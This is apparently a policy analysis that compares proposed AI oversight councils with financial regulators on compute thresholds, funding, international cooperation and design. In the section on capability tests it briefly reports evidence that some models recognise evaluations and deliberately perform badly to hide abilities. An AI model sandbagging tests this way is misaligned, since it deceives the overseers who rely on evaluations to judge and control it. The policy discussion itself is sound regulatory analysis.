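The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) includes later modifications of a model in its count of operations. The largest version of Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and well below the American one. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Anthropic has suggested financial thresholds for companies instead. Thomas, a law graduate who proposed a FINRA for AI in April, would start at 10²⁶ operations and let the supervising agency later replace that threshold with a test of capabilities.

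The case for starting with a crude measure is fairly good, since the Basel Committee's scores are also crude and supervisors have revised them several times. But those scores measure a bank's links to the rest of the system, while the number of training operations does not show who depends on a model. Tests of a model's abilities are not ready to replace the count of training operations. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, because models outgrow the tests and can change after passing them. Mehta cites evidence that some models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it. Regulators could detect banks' window dressing by comparing their December and January figures, but they have no similar way to detect a model that hides an ability.

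### A supervisor for designated companies

FSOC designated MetLife before the company's new supervisor had any rules for it, and an AI council that designated a developer today would have the same problem. CAISI is the obvious American supervisor, but the Institute for Security and Technology warns that a mandatory check before release would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint about the July bill.

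Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, far more than Congress lets agencies pay. Thomas proposes that an industry body hire these engineers with money from a levy on computing. Nguyen and colleagues worry that industry funding would create a conflict of interest, as it did when banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds before 2008. FINRA guards against this by giving members of the public 12 seats on its board and the industry 10. Nguyen and colleagues want a firmer separation, in which the people who define what counts as safe receive no industry money.

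Agencies seldom get staff for a job that doesn't exist yet. The EU's AI Office began questioning developers while it was still working out how to evaluate their models. A supervisor can learn on the job if the law defines companies' duties from the start.

### A common interest among rival states

Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) claims that financial stability bodies are largely free of ordinary politics and that an AI body could be too. This overstates the FSB's freedom from politics, since its members have been slow to finish reforms they all agreed to. The FSB succeeded with big banks because each government already wanted its own banks to hold more capital, as long as foreign rivals did too.

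Governments have weaker reasons to restrain their own AI companies than their own banks. The country that hosts a leading developer gets much of the economic and military benefit, while an attack that uses its model could happen anywhere. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote in 2023 that the United States and China both saw AI as a contest one of them would win. Claims Journal reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed America for "tying itself in knots" with ideas such as government approval of models. Thomas would make foreign developers follow American rules without giving them a vote on those rules, and doubts that Congress would ever let a Chinese company help write them. In finance, by contrast, Chinese banks are on the FSB's list and Chinese authorities are members of the FSB.

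Bremmer and Suleyman still see some common ground, because neither government wants terrorists or criminals to have a model that can design a pathogen. A council could start with that shared concern, and it might not need every country to join. Mehta thinks that agreement among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would do a lot to deter developers from moving to escape the rules. Thomas favours Google's long-term idea that each country should test its own companies' models and accept the others' approvals. Countries supervise global banks in a similar way, but this approach requires them to trust one another's tests, and hardly any such tests exist so far.

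### Time between a warning and the harm

FSOC took seventeen months to designate MetLife, whose business changed little in that time. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and by June its successor, Mythos 5, was subject to export controls. At that pace, a developer could release about eight more models in seventeen months. OpenAI's Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 also appeared by mid-July. FSOC now proposes to give a company 180 days to fix its problems, but even that is much longer than the gap between Mythos and Mythos 5.

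The comparison is a little unfair, because FSOC reviewed a company, not a product. A council could designate Anthropic once and apply the rules to each new model, as supervisors do with a bank that keeps launching new products. Nguyen and colleagues similarly recommend certifying how a developer tests and monitors its models instead of one model at one moment. Mehta would measure risk over weeks or a few quarters, and tighten controls immediately if a model crossed a danger threshold announced in advance.

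Speed matters more for AI because governments have fewer ways to limit the damage afterwards. The government could contain the damage from SVB's failure by guaranteeing deposits, but Mehta points out that nobody can act as a central bank once a dangerous AI system has spread. A council that usually acts after a crisis, as the financial ones have, would be badly suited to such a danger. It would be better suited to dangers that may take years to build up, such as thousands of companies coming to depend on the same few models.

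### Design choices in dispute

The Congressional Research Service notes that having the Treasury Secretary chair FSOC may strengthen the Treasury's hold over independent regulators and make policy more political. An AI council chaired by a cabinet member would probably also change course with each administration. The usual alternative is the head of an independent agency, but Thomas argues that this no longer offers much protection in the United States, because the president can now remove them at will. He would rely on a private board whose members serve for more than four years and can be removed only by the board. He also dismisses committees like FSOC as "cumbersome". But a cabinet member can get the president to use powers that no regulator has, which may matter more than independence for an American council whose members lack powers of their own.

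**Whether to publish warnings.** The ESRB publishes some warnings because embarrassment can push a government to act. A detailed warning about an AI model could also show attackers what the model can do. Nguyen and colleagues propose publishing general ratings, giving the detailed findings only to the developer, and classifying the most dangerous details. They want these levels defined at the outset, because officials tend to classify more and more without set limits. The council could at least disclose that it had sent a warning, who had to reply and by when. Under the June order, outsiders cannot check the NSA's test.

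A government that ignores an ESRB recommendation gets a bad grade. Thomas compares two stronger American arrangements. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the industry body for the electricity grid to propose a standard, but cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The SEC can change the rules of the bodies it supervises. Thomas would let the government set a deadline for an AI rule and write the rule itself if the industry body failed to produce an adequate one. Under Mehta's formula, a developer that withholds information automatically gets a higher risk score and stricter controls. Both proposals would put more pressure on developers than a request for an explanation, but both would require a law. An automatic rule can also punish a company because the measure it relies on is badly designed.

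**Whether the council or the regulator should come first.** Mehta would begin with a voluntary system that Congress could later make compulsory. A president could set one up without legislation, and it would show which reports and measures were useful. Thomas also thinks work could start early. He suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and that the government buy AI only from developers that meet the agreement's standards.

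A voluntary council could give Congress an excuse to do nothing more. The September accord already lets the administration argue that companies are policing themselves. Mehta raises the opposite worry, that a less benign government could take over a reporting system that companies had joined in good faith. Congress has acted on none of FSOC's recommendations for new laws, which is another reason to create a regulator before a council. An American AI council without a regulator among its members would depend on Congress for almost everything. The EU already has a regulator, so it could add a council now, perhaps by giving the AI Board the right to make recommendations that the Commission must answer.
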